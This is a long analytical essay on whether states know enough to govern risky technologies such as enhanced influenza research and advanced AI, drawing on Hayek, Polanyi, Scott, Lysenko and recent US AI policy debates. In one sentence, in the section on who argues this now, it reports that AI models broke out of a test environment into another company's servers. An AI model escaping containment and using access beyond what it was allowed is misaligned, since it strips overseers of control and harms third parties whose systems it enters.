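# The limits of state knowledge in governing risky technology: evidence from controlled research and AI oversight

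## What governing a risky technology requires a state to know

Governments have long tried to control technologies and research that could do great harm, including nuclear physics, the study of deadly pathogens, cryptography and, most recently, artificial intelligence. State-led governance means the control of a technology by public authority, through funding conditions, licences, classification, bans, inspection or state ownership. Controlled research means research that a state restricts, supervises, classifies or runs itself because of its hazards. The economist Friedrich Hayek held that nobody can gather in one place the knowledge needed to direct a complex activity. Critics in his tradition think that states govern risky technology badly because they do not know enough to do it well and often have no way of finding out.

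An agency that pays for medical research might face a difficult decision about whether to fund an experiment on bird influenza. The virologist applying wants to alter the virus until it spreads through the air between ferrets, and to record which mutations made that possible. She expects the list of mutations to help health officials decide which wild strains to worry about.

To decide well, the state would have to know how easily the altered virus would infect a laboratory worker, how far it would spread from there, and whether the published method would help somebody make it on purpose. Nobody has measured any of this, since the virus does not exist yet. The state would also have to know the benefit, which depends on whether surveillance laboratories would use the list. It would have to know whether a foreign institute or a private foundation would do the work instead, since a refusal would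 then only move the experiment. It would have to know what else would be lost to a ban, such as harmless influenza studies covered by the same wording or young researchers who leave the field. Finally, it would have to know whether people obey whatever rule it sets, in laboratories its own staff rarely visit.

A state can learn some of these things much more easily than others. Laboratory staff know whether they follow the rule, so an inspector has a fair chance of finding out. Knowledge about benefits and displaced work is spread across hundreds of people, most of whom have never written down what they know. There may be nobody who can tell the state about the hazard.

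A state has few instruments for governing a risky technology, and they differ in how much officials must know to use them. A funding condition attaches safety terms to public money and binds only those who take it. A licence requirement restricts an activity to holders the state has approved, while a ban prohibits it for everyone. Classification makes results, or the work itself, secret. Under inspection, officials examine sites and records, and under state ownership the government runs the laboratory itself. Banning all work with one named virus, for example, requires far less knowledge than licensing experiments according to whether they would make that virus spread more easily.

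### The argument, step by step

Critics rarely write the whole argument out. It has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Good control of a risky technology needs knowledge of its hazards and benefits, of who else could pursue it, of what the control displaces, and of whether people comply.
2. The state lacks much of this knowledge.
3. The state cannot acquire it in time.
4. Some other arrangement (a market, a profession, the courts, the developers themselves) has the knowledge or needs less of it.
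5. So state control will tend to fail.

The conclusion, 5, follows from the first three steps alone. Premise 4 adds a reason to choose an alternative. If everyone knows equally little, the state's failure is no reason to hand the matter to anyone in particular. Because the conclusion is qualified by "tend to", neither a single success nor a single disaster settles whether it is true.

*What AI oversight rules require governments to know* tests premise 1 for AI. *Knowledge that is spread among many people or cannot be written down* covers premise 2. *Judging which research is dangerous before it is done* covers premise 3 and the Collingridge dilemma, the observation that a technology is easiest to change while its effects are still unknown. *Whether AI developers know what governments do not* and *Forms of AI oversight that rely less on government knowledge* both discuss premise 4. The sections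 on American pathogen rules, secrecy and classification, and the state controls that worked test the conclusion against the historical record.

### Who argues this now

Most of the argument's current advocates write about AI, and much of their recent writing responds to a White House executive order of June 2026. The order directs federal agencies to develop voluntary frameworks, reporting standards and oversight mechanisms for advanced models. According to an opinion piece in Deseret News (2026), a joint task force of agencies will use a classified checklist to decide which models are dangerous enough to count as "covered frontier models". The task force will therefore have to make the same sort of hazard judgement as the agency discussed earlier.

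The bluntest reply is *Artificial Intelligence, Natural Ignorance* (2026), an essay by Jeffrey Depp for the International Center for Law & Economics. Depp complains that Washington argues over whether federal or state government should regulate AI, when it should first ask whether either has "the knowledge, incentives, or institutional capacity" to do so. His answer is no, and he argues that neither level of government has the knowledge "necessary to determine what AI should become". But an official who wants to stop a model from helping someone to culture a pathogen does not need that knowledge, just as the funding agency does not need a theory of the future of virology. Depp's argument is therefore much weaker against a narrow prohibition than against a state that tries to steer a whole industry. He may agree, since the Committee for Justice, where he is senior counsel, reports in its *CFJ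 Op-Ed* on the essay that he does not want AI to exist in a "regulatory vacuum". He still holds premise 3 in its strongest form, because he thinks uncertainty is built into innovation and better data will not remove it.

The International Center for Law & Economics itself takes a milder position than Depp on this point. Its *ICLE Comments to OSTP on AI Regulatory Reform*, sent to the White House science office, recommends "strategic forbearance", which means applying existing laws on fraud, discrimination and product safety, collecting evidence, and holding off on rules written specifically for AI. The Center draws on the economics of options to argue that early rules are hard to undo, so a regulator who waits keeps the chance to write a better one. A regulator who does not wait, it argues, will make what economists call targeting errors, forbidding useful things while missing harmful ones.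 The Center's model case is commercial spaceflight. In 2004 Congress let the Federal Aviation Administration license launches and investigate accidents but, by the Center's account, barred the agency from writing safety rules until 2023 unless a serious incident occurred. Operators had to warn passengers of the risks and get their written consent. The Center says the agency now has enough flight data to base its standards on evidence.

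If that is right, a state can learn if it observes before it regulates, and premise 3 is false of spaceflight. The method may not carry over to virus research. The passenger who signs the consent form is the person most likely to die in the rocket, whereas people who live near a virus laboratory are not asked for their consent, and the first serious incident may be the one that everyone wanted to avoid. Nor is ignorance a general reason to leave a technology alone. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Artificial Regulation* accepts that regulators face the knowledge problem critics describe, but concludes that it leads them to do too little as well as too much. The Yale Journal on Regulation's *Epistemic Humility as a Principle of Adaptive Regulation* also accepts the problem, and argues that agencies should stop assuming they can get a rule right the first time.

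Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, is a prominent opponent of controlling AI through a worldwide authority, which he calls "unwise and unlikely to work" in *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics* (2023). His reasons are only partly about knowledge. He argues that countries will not give up a capability their rivals are building, and that those that sign a treaty may cheat. He also questions how much of the success in limiting nuclear weapons is due to treaties rather than to the high cost of making a bomb, which software does not share. States would struggle to know whether others were complying, because computing power and data have so many harmless uses that an inspector could not easily tell a forbidden project from a permitted one. He also worries that precautionary rules cut short the trial and error through which people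 learn. Still, he accepts that autonomous weapons may call for some precautionary regulation, and he quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's warning that our approach to existential risks "cannot be one of trial-and-error".

Thierer's later writing is more about power. In the R Street Institute's *The Sanders-Casar “Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act” is AI Authoritarianism* (2026), he and Nicholas Thielman attack a bill in Congress that would pause AI development for an indeterminate time and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. They object that the bill would damage innovation, competition and free speech and give the government unprecedented control. These objections would apply even if the new department had perfect knowledge. Thierer and Thielman also cite a projected $10.3 trillion of spending on AI infrastructure between 2025 and 2032, which is in some tension with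 the earlier claim about compliance because construction on that scale is hard to hide. It would still be hard to see who is doing what with finished models on ordinary machines.

Critics give two answers about what would do better than the state, and the two do not fit together very well. One is that somebody else has the knowledge. Stout (2026), in *Open Models, Closed Minds*, argues that a company selling access to a model can see suspicious accounts, payments and patterns of queries "long before any regulator can". This is probably true, but the company does not always detect problems in time or manage to stop them. Stout also reports that three Chinese laboratories drew more than 16 million exchanges out of Anthropic's Claude models through some 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and that in July 2026 OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and into another company's servers.

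Others argue that nobody has the knowledge needed to govern a risky technology and that only experiment will produce it. The Adam Smith Institute's *We can't regulate if we don't know* argues that the people who build AI do not know what it will be good for or what might go wrong, so officials certainly do not. Depp's *Only Markets Can Regulate AI* (2026) adds that the market disciplines firms during this experiment, since those that neglect safety lose customers. That works where the customer is the one who gets hurt. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) looks to the courts instead, arguing that the general principles of the common law do not depend on anyone's forecast.

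### The case for the state

Risky technology can harm people other than those who choose to take the risk. A laboratory that skimps on ventilation keeps the savings, but if a pathogen escapes, the public can suffer an epidemic. Economists call this kind of harm an externality, and it is one of the oldest reasons for regulation. Brookings' *Balancing market innovation incentives and regulation in AI* applies the idea to research itself, arguing that markets left alone may not push invention at the right speed or in the right direction. The critics' point about dispersed knowledge does not answer this argument, because a firm may know the danger well and still have no reason to reduce it.

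A state can also compel companies to act. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) recounts how the Commerce Department used export controls in June 2026 to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models, which no customer or trade association could have done. The government lifted the restriction within weeks, after informal negotiations. The R Street Institute's *Anthropic model takedown fuels warning of ‘ad hoc’ AI regulation* (2026) reports that Thierer and Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute objected to the "escalation of government intervention". A state can also compel companies to disclose information. California and New York have passed laws that require the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents. *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) proposes a register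 of frontier models, so that a government would at least know which ones exist.

Forced disclosure is the defenders' best reply to premise 3. If the developer knows something that the regulator does not, the regulator's ignorance is partly due to the law, which legislators can change. But a government has to know roughly what to ask to get a useful answer from a developer. The European Union's AI Act requires developers to report serious incidents, and the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* values this duty because it keeps regulators from missing dangers they did not know about. The same analysis finds, however, that the Act defines a "serious incident" only for AI systems, which the Act treats as distinct from general-purpose models.

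Few defenders claim that governments already know enough. Hadfield and Clark (2023), in *Regulatory Markets*, say that legislatures and regulators lack the specialised technical knowledge, but they object to leaving regulation to industry because nobody could then hold the industry to account. Ramzanali and Lenhart want Congress to create an expert agency, and admit that no public body has the necessary technical depth. John Nay and Troy Paredes, in The Regulatory Review's *Regulatory Policy and Practice on AI’s Frontier*, think that agencies should hire more computer scientists, cryptographers and AI researchers. (Both work for the company Norm Ai, which Nay founded.) The dispute is therefore mostly over premise 3, whether the state can learn in time, and much less over premise 2. Hiring experts gives the state access to what they already know, but it will not help the funding agency with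 a virus that no expert has seen.

### Incentives and slow law

Two other complaints against the state usually accompany this one. The first is that officials have bad incentives. In *The Fatal Conceit Gets a GPU Cluster* (2026), Depp draws on the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock to argue that a commission with power over AI companies would come under pressure from interest groups and the largest firms, and would give in. Depp keeps this separate from the argument about knowledge. Others combine the two, as the Adam Smith Institute does when it adds that bureaucrats are "armed as they are with the wrong incentives to boot". The problems are distinct, because perfectly honest and public-spirited officials would face the same knowledge problem, and officials who knew everything would still face pressure from lobbies. They also need different remedies, since a better-informed agency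 may be just as easy to capture.

The second complaint is that law is slow. In January 2018 General Motors asked the American road-safety regulator to exempt a self-driving car from rules that assume a human driver. According to the International Center for Law & Economics, the regulator spent 15 months on the petition before seeking public comment, and had made no final decision when the company gave up in 2020. Both ignorance and procedure may have contributed to the delay. An agency that cannot tell whether a car is safe will put off deciding, and outsiders cannot distinguish this from a procedural backlog. But if a regulator already knows what it needs to know and its procedures still take two years, more knowledge will not speed them up.

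### Four explanations of a failure

Suppose that the agency funds the experiment and the virus gets out. Or suppose that it refuses, and a pandemic arrives that the work would have helped to spot. There are four things that might have gone wrong on the state's side:

(a) The state could not have known the decisive fact, because nobody had it or because the people who had it could not have passed it on in time.

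The state could have known about the leaks, because the laboratory had a record of them, but nobody at the agency asked for it.

The state acted against what it knew. Its own reviewers warned against the project, but a director who wanted a scientific triumph approved it anyway.

(d) The state knew but lacked the power. It refused the money, a private donor paid, and no law reached the donor.

The argument directly predicts only failures of type (a). Repeated failures of type (c) would vindicate Buchanan and Tullock rather than Hayek, and type (d) is closer to what Thierer fears from unenforceable treaties. Slow lawmaking also mostly belongs under (d), because a state that gains a power two years late did not have it when it was needed.

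It is hard to distinguish a state that lacked knowledge from one that failed to look for it or use it. After an accident, investigators can usually find a memo that somebody should have read. Hindsight makes the memo seem easy to find, but the agency may have had thousands of other documents to search. Not knowing where to look is arguably a lack of knowledge in itself, though inspectors are also responsible for looking. Judging a particular case requires asking who held the information at the time, whether the state had a practical way to get it, and whether anything then available set it apart from other information.

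## Knowledge that is spread among many people or cannot be written down

The idea that a state lacks the knowledge to direct a complex activity comes from a dispute over socialism. Around 1920 the economist Ludwig von Mises argued that a planned economy could not calculate rationally without market prices. Socialist economists replied that a planning board with data on resources and wants could work out the right allocation. Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, answered that no board ever has the data, because the facts exist only as incomplete and often contradictory fragments held by separate people. If a board did have the data, he argued, deciding what to produce would be a problem of pure logic.

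Hayek thinks that "knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place" is as useful to society as knowledge of a better technique. A shipper with this knowledge makes a living by finding cargo for steamers that would otherwise sail half empty, and an estate agent knows which houses are about to come free. Such knowledge is not scientific, because it contains no general rules. It also goes out of date quickly, since knowing that a ship has spare room is useless once the ship has sailed.

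A central board cannot get this knowledge by asking for it, because the answer would come as statistics. Statisticians have to lump together things that differ in place or quality, and a particular decision may depend on the differences they drop. The board would also act too late. Hayek thinks that economic problems arise only because something has changed, and that a factory keeps its costs down by making small adjustments every day. He concludes that the person on the spot has to make the decision.

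A person with local knowledge knows little about what is happening elsewhere, but Hayek argues that prices help people respond to it anyway. If a tin mine closes or somebody finds a new use for tin, the price of tin rises. Manufacturers use less tin without knowing which happened. Some switch to a substitute, the price of the substitute rises, and its users economise too. Thousands of people adjust in the right direction although hardly any know the cause. Hayek compares them to an engineer who watches the hands of a few dials. He does not claim that the adjustment is perfect, and he says that it works less well when prices are rigid.

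The argument about dispersed knowledge contains two claims. The first is that no central authority can gather this knowledge, and the second is that prices let people act on it without anyone gathering it. Critics of technology regulation tend to quote the first, but only the second gives a reason to think anyone else would do better than the state.

Hayek also concedes that a body of well-chosen experts may be best placed to command the available *scientific* knowledge, though he adds that this only moves the problem to choosing the experts. His followers rarely mention this concession.

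### Polanyi on skill and on science

Michael Polanyi, a Hungarian-born chemist who became a philosopher, wrote about knowledge that its holder cannot put into words. His standard example, in *Tacit Knowing* (Polanyi 1962), is a cyclist who keeps her balance without knowing how. Medical students can learn every symptom from a textbook and still be unable to diagnose anyone until they have practised at the bedside. Klaus Fuchs, who passed atomic secrets to the Soviet Union, hesitated to identify a suspected accomplice from photographs and recognised the man only when investigators showed him a film of the man walking.

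Polanyi does not think that such knowledge is beyond study. An observer can film a swimmer and identify some of the movements that keep her afloat. But a pupil who has learned each movement must still discover for himself how to combine them. A safety manual for handling infected animals has the same limitation, and an inspector who has read the manual knows much less than the technician who works by it. The state can hire the technician, though, or have its inspectors train in a laboratory. Tacit knowledge is out of reach for a state that only reads reports, and within reach for one that employs practitioners. (It is also out of reach for a thief who has only the documents, which matters for weapons programmes.)

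Polanyi's other argument, in *The Republic of Science* (1962), is about how scientists coordinate their work. He imagines helpers who have to finish a huge jigsaw puzzle quickly. They do best when they work in sight of each other, so that whenever one of them fits a piece, the others look for the next step it has made possible. If they divided the pieces and worked in separate rooms, few of the pieces in any one room would fit together. Scientists respond to each other's progress in the same way by reading published results, which serve the same function as prices in a market. Nobody understands the whole of science, but each scientist can judge neighbouring fields, and these overlapping judgements produce common standards from astronomy to medicine. Polanyi concludes that trying to direct the work centrally would bring progress "virtually to a standstill".

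Part of Polanyi's evidence comes from his own experience. In 1945 the body that funded British universities asked the Royal Society to list neglected subjects. Polanyi helped to compile the list for chemistry and found it vague and trivial. The Society recommended a strong school of analytical chemistry, but nobody ever mentioned this to Polanyi, although he was professor of physical chemistry at Manchester. The episode shows that one committee had little to add to what universities were already doing, which is limited support for his conclusion that no central authority can improve on them.

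Polanyi also recalls a BBC programme of January 1945 on which he and Bertrand Russell could not think of any technical use for the theory of relativity. The first atomic bomb exploded a few months later. Polanyi takes this to show that nobody can foresee the uses of a discovery, and Einstein indeed could not have foreseen the bomb in 1905. But by January 1945 the American government was spending enormous sums on building one, so it knew something about the future of physics that Polanyi and Russell, both very well informed, did not.

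Polanyi lists the criteria by which scientists judge research as plausibility, scientific value (accuracy, importance to the rest of the field and the interest of the subject) and originality, but does not include danger. The experiment that makes bird influenza spread between ferrets might score well on all of these criteria, and a community that rewards surprising results will be drawn towards it. Polanyi's argument therefore works against ministers who want to choose which problems are promising, but it gives no reason to expect that scientists left to themselves will avoid the dangerous ones. He even grants that the state can stop research, which is the power a regulator would want here: "You can kill or mutilate the advance of science, you cannot shape it."

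### Scott on legibility

Legibility is the political scientist James Scott's term for how far a state can see, count and classify what it governs. *Seeing Like a State* (Scott, 1998) begins with the forests of Prussia and Saxony in the late eighteenth century, where officials wanted to know how much revenue to expect from timber. Johann Gottlieb Beckmann sent assistants through a sample plot with boxes of coloured nails, one colour for each of five sizes of tree. They marked every tree with a nail of the right colour, and Beckmann calculated the number of trees of each size by subtracting the leftover nails from the number they had started with. Foresters could then estimate the value of the whole forest. Their figures left out whatever brought the crown no money, including the fodder, thatch, bark and resin that villagers took from the same trees.

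The foresters then planted new forests to fit their tables, with trees of one species and age in straight rows. According to Scott's 2010 essay for Cato Unbound's *About this Issue*, these forests gave a steady supply of cheap timber for nearly a century. After that the soil was exhausted and yields fell, and trees of a single kind and age proved very vulnerable to storms and disease.

Hayek's planner fails because he does not know enough. Levy (2010), in *Letters Department*, points out that Scott's officials instead reshape society, sometimes breaking it, until they can know it, and that they often learn much of what they need for administration. The damage comes from what they destroy along the way. A farmer in the Ethiopian region of Tigray grew about fifteen crops a season and knew when and how deep to sow each one in each plot. When the government moved farmers like him to distant settlement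 camps in the 1980s, this knowledge was almost useless there. Scott calls such practical knowledge *mētis*, a Greek word, and says that it comes only from experience.

Scott accepts that legibility can be useful. Several towns in Connecticut have a "Durham Road", which suits residents, but the name "Route 77" makes it easier for an ambulance crew to find a driver bleeding to death after a crash. He argues that full disasters require four things together: simplification by the state, an uncritical faith in rational design, an authoritarian government willing to use force, and a society too weak to resist. A funding agency in a democracy has the first and perhaps some of the second.

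Economists have often read Scott as an ally of Hayek. DeLong (1999), in *Seeing One's Intellectual Roots*, treats *Seeing Like a State* as the last stage of the Austrian school's long fight against central planning. Scott had already written in the book that he was not making a case for the unfettered markets that Hayek and Milton Friedman urged. He argued that large-scale capitalism reduces local variety as readily as the state does, except that for capitalists the simplification has to be profitable.

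### How the three claims differ

Suppose an agency wants to know whether a virus laboratory is safe. The technician on duty knows that a freezer there has had a faulty seal since Tuesday and could say so in one sentence, but the agency's annual form has no space for it, and someone will have fixed the seal by the time the form arrives. Hayek described this difficulty, and a quick way to report faults would partly solve it.

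The same technician knows how to hold an infected ferret so that it does not bite her, but she could not explain how, however much she wrote. Polanyi called this tacit knowledge. Faster reporting would not convey it to the agency, which would need to employ her or send somebody to work beside her for a year.

Suppose the agency, which knows about neither the freezer nor the ferret, decides to count training certificates. The laboratory sends the technician on courses during the hours when she used to check the freezers, so it becomes more dangerous even as its figures improve. Scott argues that the way a state measures things changes them, and this would be true even if every certificate were genuine.

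Polanyi's argument about science adds the case where nobody has the knowledge yet, so there is nobody to ask, as with a virus that no one has made. Showing that one of these difficulties exists does not show that the others do, so a critic who cites Hayek, Polanyi and Scott together against a regulation should say which difficulty applies.

### Risks that have no price

Hayek's tin has a price because somebody owns it and others want it. The danger that a badly ventilated laboratory poses to its neighbours is an externality that nobody trades, so it has no price. The technicians might ask for higher wages if they noticed the danger, and an insurer might raise its premium if the law would make the laboratory pay for an epidemic. But the neighbours sell nothing to the laboratory, so the risk to them does not change any price that the head of the laboratory watches.

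Hayek knew that prices can leave out harm to others. In *The Road to Serfdom*, published the year before his 1945 article, he accepted that the harm from factory smoke cannot be confined to the factory's owner, and that a government may restrict poisonous substances without abandoning competition. People who use the article to argue against all safety regulation go further than he did.

A government can sometimes apply Hayek's reasoning within a regulation by creating the missing price. In 1990 the United States Congress capped the sulphur dioxide that power stations could emit and let their owners trade permits. Officials had to decide how much pollution to allow in total, but they did not need to know which station could cut its emissions most cheaply, because the owners knew, and the price of a permit gave them a reason to act on that knowledge.

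Liability works much less well for rare catastrophes. Suppose an escaped virus would do $1 trillion of damage, the yearly chance of an escape is one in ten thousand, and the laboratory's owner could pay at most $100 million. The expected harm is $100 million a year, but the owner's expected liability is only $10,000 a year, so the threat of being sued gives the owner no reason to spend more than that on removing the risk. Compulsory insurance would narrow the gap if insurers had enough past accidents to calculate a premium, but they have none for a virus that does not exist yet.

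Knowledge of a hazard can also fail to reach the people who need it within a single firm. Gogoll (2026), in *The Ethical Knowledge Gap*, applies Hayek's argument to software companies. A developer may know that a system keeps users' data for 72 hours after they delete it but consider this an ordinary engineering trade-off, while a manager who would see a privacy problem does not know about the delay. Gogoll argues that prices help to bring together knowledge that matters for efficiency, but that nothing comparable exists for knowledge that matters for ethics. If he is right, "the company knows" is often an exaggeration, and a critic who wants to leave safety to developers must explain how the knowledge would reach the person in the company who decides.

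Hayek's claim about prices fails for risks that fall on strangers and that no law has managed to price. His claim about central authorities survives, although it is more plausible for some kinds of knowledge a state needs than for others. An agency that bans a class of influenza experiments will struggle to find out which harmless studies it has stopped, or how a particular laboratory could have made the work safe for less money. This is knowledge of time and place, whereas how easily a virus spreads through the air is a scientific question, and Hayek conceded that experts may be the best people to answer those. His argument is therefore much stronger against detailed instructions about how to work safely than against a judgement that some experiment is too dangerous to do.

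### Three replies to Hayek

In a passage quoted in Man Without Qualities' *Vermeule's Hayek* (2008), the legal scholar Adrian Vermeule says that Hayek unfairly compares the combined product of many minds in a market with the product of a single planner's mind. No modern state has a single planner, and policy comes from legislatures, agencies and committees that also combine many sources of information. Vermeule sees related mistakes elsewhere, including in arguments for lawmaking by common-law courts. He claims only that we cannot use Hayek's analysis to determine when governments do better than markets.

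Vermeule is right that Hayek often writes as if a single mind did the planning, but Hayek's point about statistics still holds. An agency of five thousand people that works from annual returns will miss the faulty freezer just as a lone planner would, because the form had no space for it. Vermeule does show that we have to compare actual channels of information, including prices, which also lose information.

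Vermeule (2015), in *Local and Global Knowledge in the Administrative State*, describes a trade-off between local and global knowledge. People close to a problem know its details, while those further away can see how it relates to everything else. He finds this trade-off in the choice between government and market, and in disputes between specialised agencies and the White House office that reviews their rules. The distinction is useful for hazards because the chance of a rare accident is global knowledge. A laboratory that has used one model of safety cabinet for ten years without trouble has learned very little about a fault that appears once in a thousand years of use. Somebody who collects reports from two thousand such laboratories would expect to see the fault twice a year.

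Cass Sunstein, who ran that White House office from 2009 to 2012, defends the state's knowledge more directly in a 2016 article, calling the executive "the most knowledgeable branch" of the American government. Agencies employ large numbers of scientists, economists and engineers. They also publish proposed rules and have to consider the comments, so people with scattered knowledge can contribute it. Members of Congress have small staffs and hundreds of subjects to cover, and a judge learns mostly what the parties to one case choose to present. Sunstein concludes that the other branches should often be reluctant to override the executive on questions of fact.

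Sunstein is probably right that agencies know more than Congress and the courts, but Hayek was comparing the state with everybody outside it. An agency that knows far more than a judge can still know far less than the laboratories. Public comment helps only with knowledge that people can write down, and only when they have noticed the proposal and think commenting is worth their time. *Expert knowledge and the administrative state* names Sunstein among the scholars who endorse the growing powers of agencies, and objects that the reliability of experts depends on the institutions around them. This objection is stronger than the usual complaint that officials are ignorant, because it applies even to an agency full of excellent scientists.

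In a 2023 column for Project Syndicate, the economist Daron Acemoglu accepts most of what Hayek says but concludes that defending decentralisation could require more regulation. He reads Hayek's 1945 article as an argument for decentralisation in general, not just against centralisation by the state. Google and Microsoft were then leading the development of large AI models, and he feared that much of humanity might end up getting its information from the same model. Hayek's article gives this reading some support. It describes handing the planning to organised industries, "in other words, monopoly", as a halfway house between central planning and competition, which few people like when they see it.

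Acemoglu also considers whether AI might rescue central planning by doing the computing that markets do now. He doubts it, because Hayek was concerned with the creation of new information as much as with processing what exists, and because power concentrated in a central authority would be dangerous however well it computed. (The Foundation for American Innovation has a more modest hope, that AI could help regulators to predict whether a given rule will work.)

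Decentralisation is harder to recommend when the activity is dangerous. If fifty laboratories work on a virus instead of two, more people will apply what they know to it, but it can also escape from fifty places. If each laboratory decides for itself whether the experiment is safe enough, the most optimistic one will go ahead. In the tin market, by contrast, a manufacturer that misjudges loses money and the others carry on.

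### Lysenko and Soviet genetics

Some five million Ukrainians died in the famine of the early 1930s. Acemoglu argues that Stalin had enough information and used it to take as much grain as he could, so ignorance did not cause the famine. The most notorious case of a state ruining a science raises the same question of whether the state lacked information or misused it.

In the 1920s and early 1930s Soviet genetics was among the best in the world. Sergei Chetverikov had helped found the genetics of wild populations, and Nikolai Vavilov had built an enormous crop seed collection. The American geneticist Hermann Muller, who later won a Nobel Prize, moved to the Soviet Union to work. The agronomist Trofim Lysenko became famous at about the same time for chilling moistened winter wheat seeds so that farmers could sow them in spring. He later claimed that changes in a plant's surroundings could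 change its heredity, and he rejected the concept of the gene. Much of his evidence came from questionnaires filled in by collective farms, whose chairmen had good reason to report success.

Lysenko became president of the national academy of agricultural sciences in 1938. The police arrested Vavilov, his leading critic, in 1940, and he died in prison in 1943. Geneticists kept working and objecting. In April 1948 Yuri Zhdanov, who headed the Communist Party's science department, criticised Lysenko in a lecture to party officials. Lysenko complained to Stalin, who took his side and edited the speech Lysenko was to give to the academy that summer. At the end of the session, in August, Lysenko announced that the party's Central Committee had approved the speech.

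That decided the question for the whole country, so ministries closed laboratories and withdrew textbooks, and universities stopped teaching genetics. In 1955 about three hundred scientists signed a letter of protest, and Lysenko lost the presidency of the academy the next year, but Nikita Khrushchev continued to protect him. Geneticists could not attack Lysenko openly until Khrushchev fell from power in October 1964. Lysenko lost his research institute in 1965, and genetics returned to the universities.

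The damage is hard to measure. Historians often repeat an estimate that some 3,000 biologists lost their posts or their freedom, but nobody can count the discoveries they would have made. The ban also came at a very bad time, because Soviet students were learning Lysenko's biology when Watson and Crick published the structure of DNA in 1953. Some genetics research continued under pressure until 1948, and by the late 1950s geneticists had found shelter in a new institute in Novosibirsk and in the laboratories of the nuclear physicists. Polanyi therefore somewhat overstated the interruption when he wrote in 1962 that the Soviets had stopped research in genetics for twenty-five years.

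Hayek's knowledge problem explains little of this, because the Soviet state acted against knowledge that it had. Geneticists' knowledge was published, general and scientific, and Stalin's own science adviser had passed some of it on. Hayek also remarked that relying on experts only shifts the difficulty to choosing them, which fits this case very well. Stalin chose Lysenko and then made it dangerous to tell him he was wrong, so the state, which had not been ignorant in 1948, became more ignorant every year afterwards.

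### Did planning or punishment do the damage?

A defender of Polanyi could still blame central planning. Every Soviet biologist worked for the state, so one decision in Moscow could shut down a whole field. In Britain, Lysenko might have gained control of one or two universities, but geneticists elsewhere would have kept publishing.

Soviet physicists and engineers all worked for one state, which set their goals and paid for their work. Its police arrested both the engineer Sergei Korolev and the physicist Lev Landau in 1938. Yet Soviet physicists tested an atomic bomb in 1949 and a thermonuclear one in 1953, and won Nobel Prizes in 1958 and 1962. Korolev's engineers launched the first satellite in 1957 and the first man into space in 1961. So neither planning nor terror was enough by itself to ruin a field.

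The Soviet state decided which conclusions were true in genetics, but largely refrained from doing so in physics. It came close in 1949, when officials prepared a conference to denounce relativity and quantum mechanics as bourgeois idealism, then cancelled it. According to a story physicists told later, the head of the bomb project had warned that a bomb could not be built without those theories. Whether or not the story is accurate, the leadership badly wanted a bomb, and officials would have found it difficult to report one that failed to explode as a success, whereas they could blame a poor wheat harvest on the weather or saboteurs.

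This makes the punishment of criticism the better explanation, though the comparison covers only two fields. Polanyi's reply is that Soviet science advanced only where original minds chose their own problems. That may well be true of much of the physics behind the bomb, but hardly of the bomb itself, which Stalin ordered. Polanyi's argument also excluded applied work in government laboratories, so the bomb does not strictly refute it.

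Soviet planning did some damage even when the state was not executing people. The Soviet Moon rocket failed on all four launches between 1969 and 1972, after rival design bureaus had spent years competing for ministers' favour. In the late 1960s the government decided to base its main line of computers on IBM's System/360, which many Soviet engineers thought wasted their own designs. Soviet planners did best when they already knew that a project was possible. They knew that an atomic bomb would work because the Americans had used two, and Soviet spies had supplied much of the design for the first Soviet bomb.

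## Judging which research is dangerous before it is done

The Soviet bomb-makers had an American example to follow, but an agency that screens research for danger is trying to stop a result that nobody has produced yet. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge argued that every attempt to control a new technology runs into a version of this difficulty. Early on, a society could easily change the technology but knows too little about the harm to justify doing so. By the time it knows about the harm, "control has become costly and slow", as Collingridge put it in a passage quoted by Genus and Stirling in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018). Later writers call this the Collingridge dilemma.

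Leaded petrol is a good example. American companies began to sell it in 1923. By the 1970s, when the harm to children had become hard to dispute, car makers had designed engines around it and refineries had built the plant to supply it. The United States did not ban it for road vehicles until 1996. Collingridge called this sort of dependence entrenchment. But the early ignorance was partly man-made. Several doctors warned about the lead in 1925, and for decades afterwards the field deferred to Robert Kehoe, an industry-paid scientist whose findings had set a limit for safe exposure that turned out to be wrong. Genus and Stirling list a "Kehoe" problem, in which a few experts dominate a subject, among Collingridge's obstacles to good monitoring.

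Collingridge's own cases were mostly large engineering projects such as tower blocks, nuclear power and the space shuttle. In one respect, research is easier to control than these, because it can be controlled early. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, places risks from research itself among those that societies have found easier to manage, and diffuse, loosely defined technological capabilities among the harder ones. Liebert and Schmidt (2010), in *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience*, suggest a reason. Much modern research has a practical purpose from the start, so an assessor can examine what the researchers intend before anybody knows what will come of it. For example, a virologist who wants her influenza virus to spread between ferrets states that aim in her application.

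Research, however, is much harder to control late than a product such as leaded petrol, which a government can eventually ban. Once a list of mutations has been published, the government cannot recall every copy. Control therefore depends almost entirely on the early decision, when the agency knows least about the risks.

### Unknown odds and unknown outcomes

The chemists who introduced chlorofluorocarbons as refrigerants around 1930 knew less about the risks than someone betting on a bent coin, who does not know the odds but does know the possible outcomes. They worried about fire and poisoning, and the new gases posed little risk of either. Nobody considered damage to the ozone layer until the 1970s.

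The usual way to make a decision under risk is to multiply the value of each outcome by its probability and add up the results. This requires a complete list of outcomes as well as their probabilities. An official who has the list but not the probabilities can still try a range of probabilities or prepare for the worst outcome, but if the list is incomplete, the worst outcome may be missing from it.

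Collingridge thought that early decisions about technology are made in ignorance that no forecast can remedy. He advised officials to choose whatever they could most easily correct later. Genus and Stirling explain that such a choice has a low "control cost", meaning that mistakes would cost little to fix. Small units with short lead times and low fixed costs tend to qualify, but a nuclear power station does not. Liebert and Schmidt comment that taking these criteria seriously could mean that nobody develops new technologies any more.

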